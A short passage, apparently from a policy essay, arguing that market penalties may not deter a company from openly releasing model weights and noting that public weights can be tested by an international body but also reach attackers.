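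Market penalties may also have little effect on a company that gives its model away. If it earned $500 million a year, losing 20 per cent of that would cost it $100 million, even if it were certain to be caught. The threat of that loss could persuade it to pay $20 million for tests, but not to cancel a release that it expected to attract several hundred million dollars in investment. Once the weights were public, the international body could download and test the model without anyone's consent. It could then warn governments, banks and hospitals about the model's capabilities, but attackers would have the model too.
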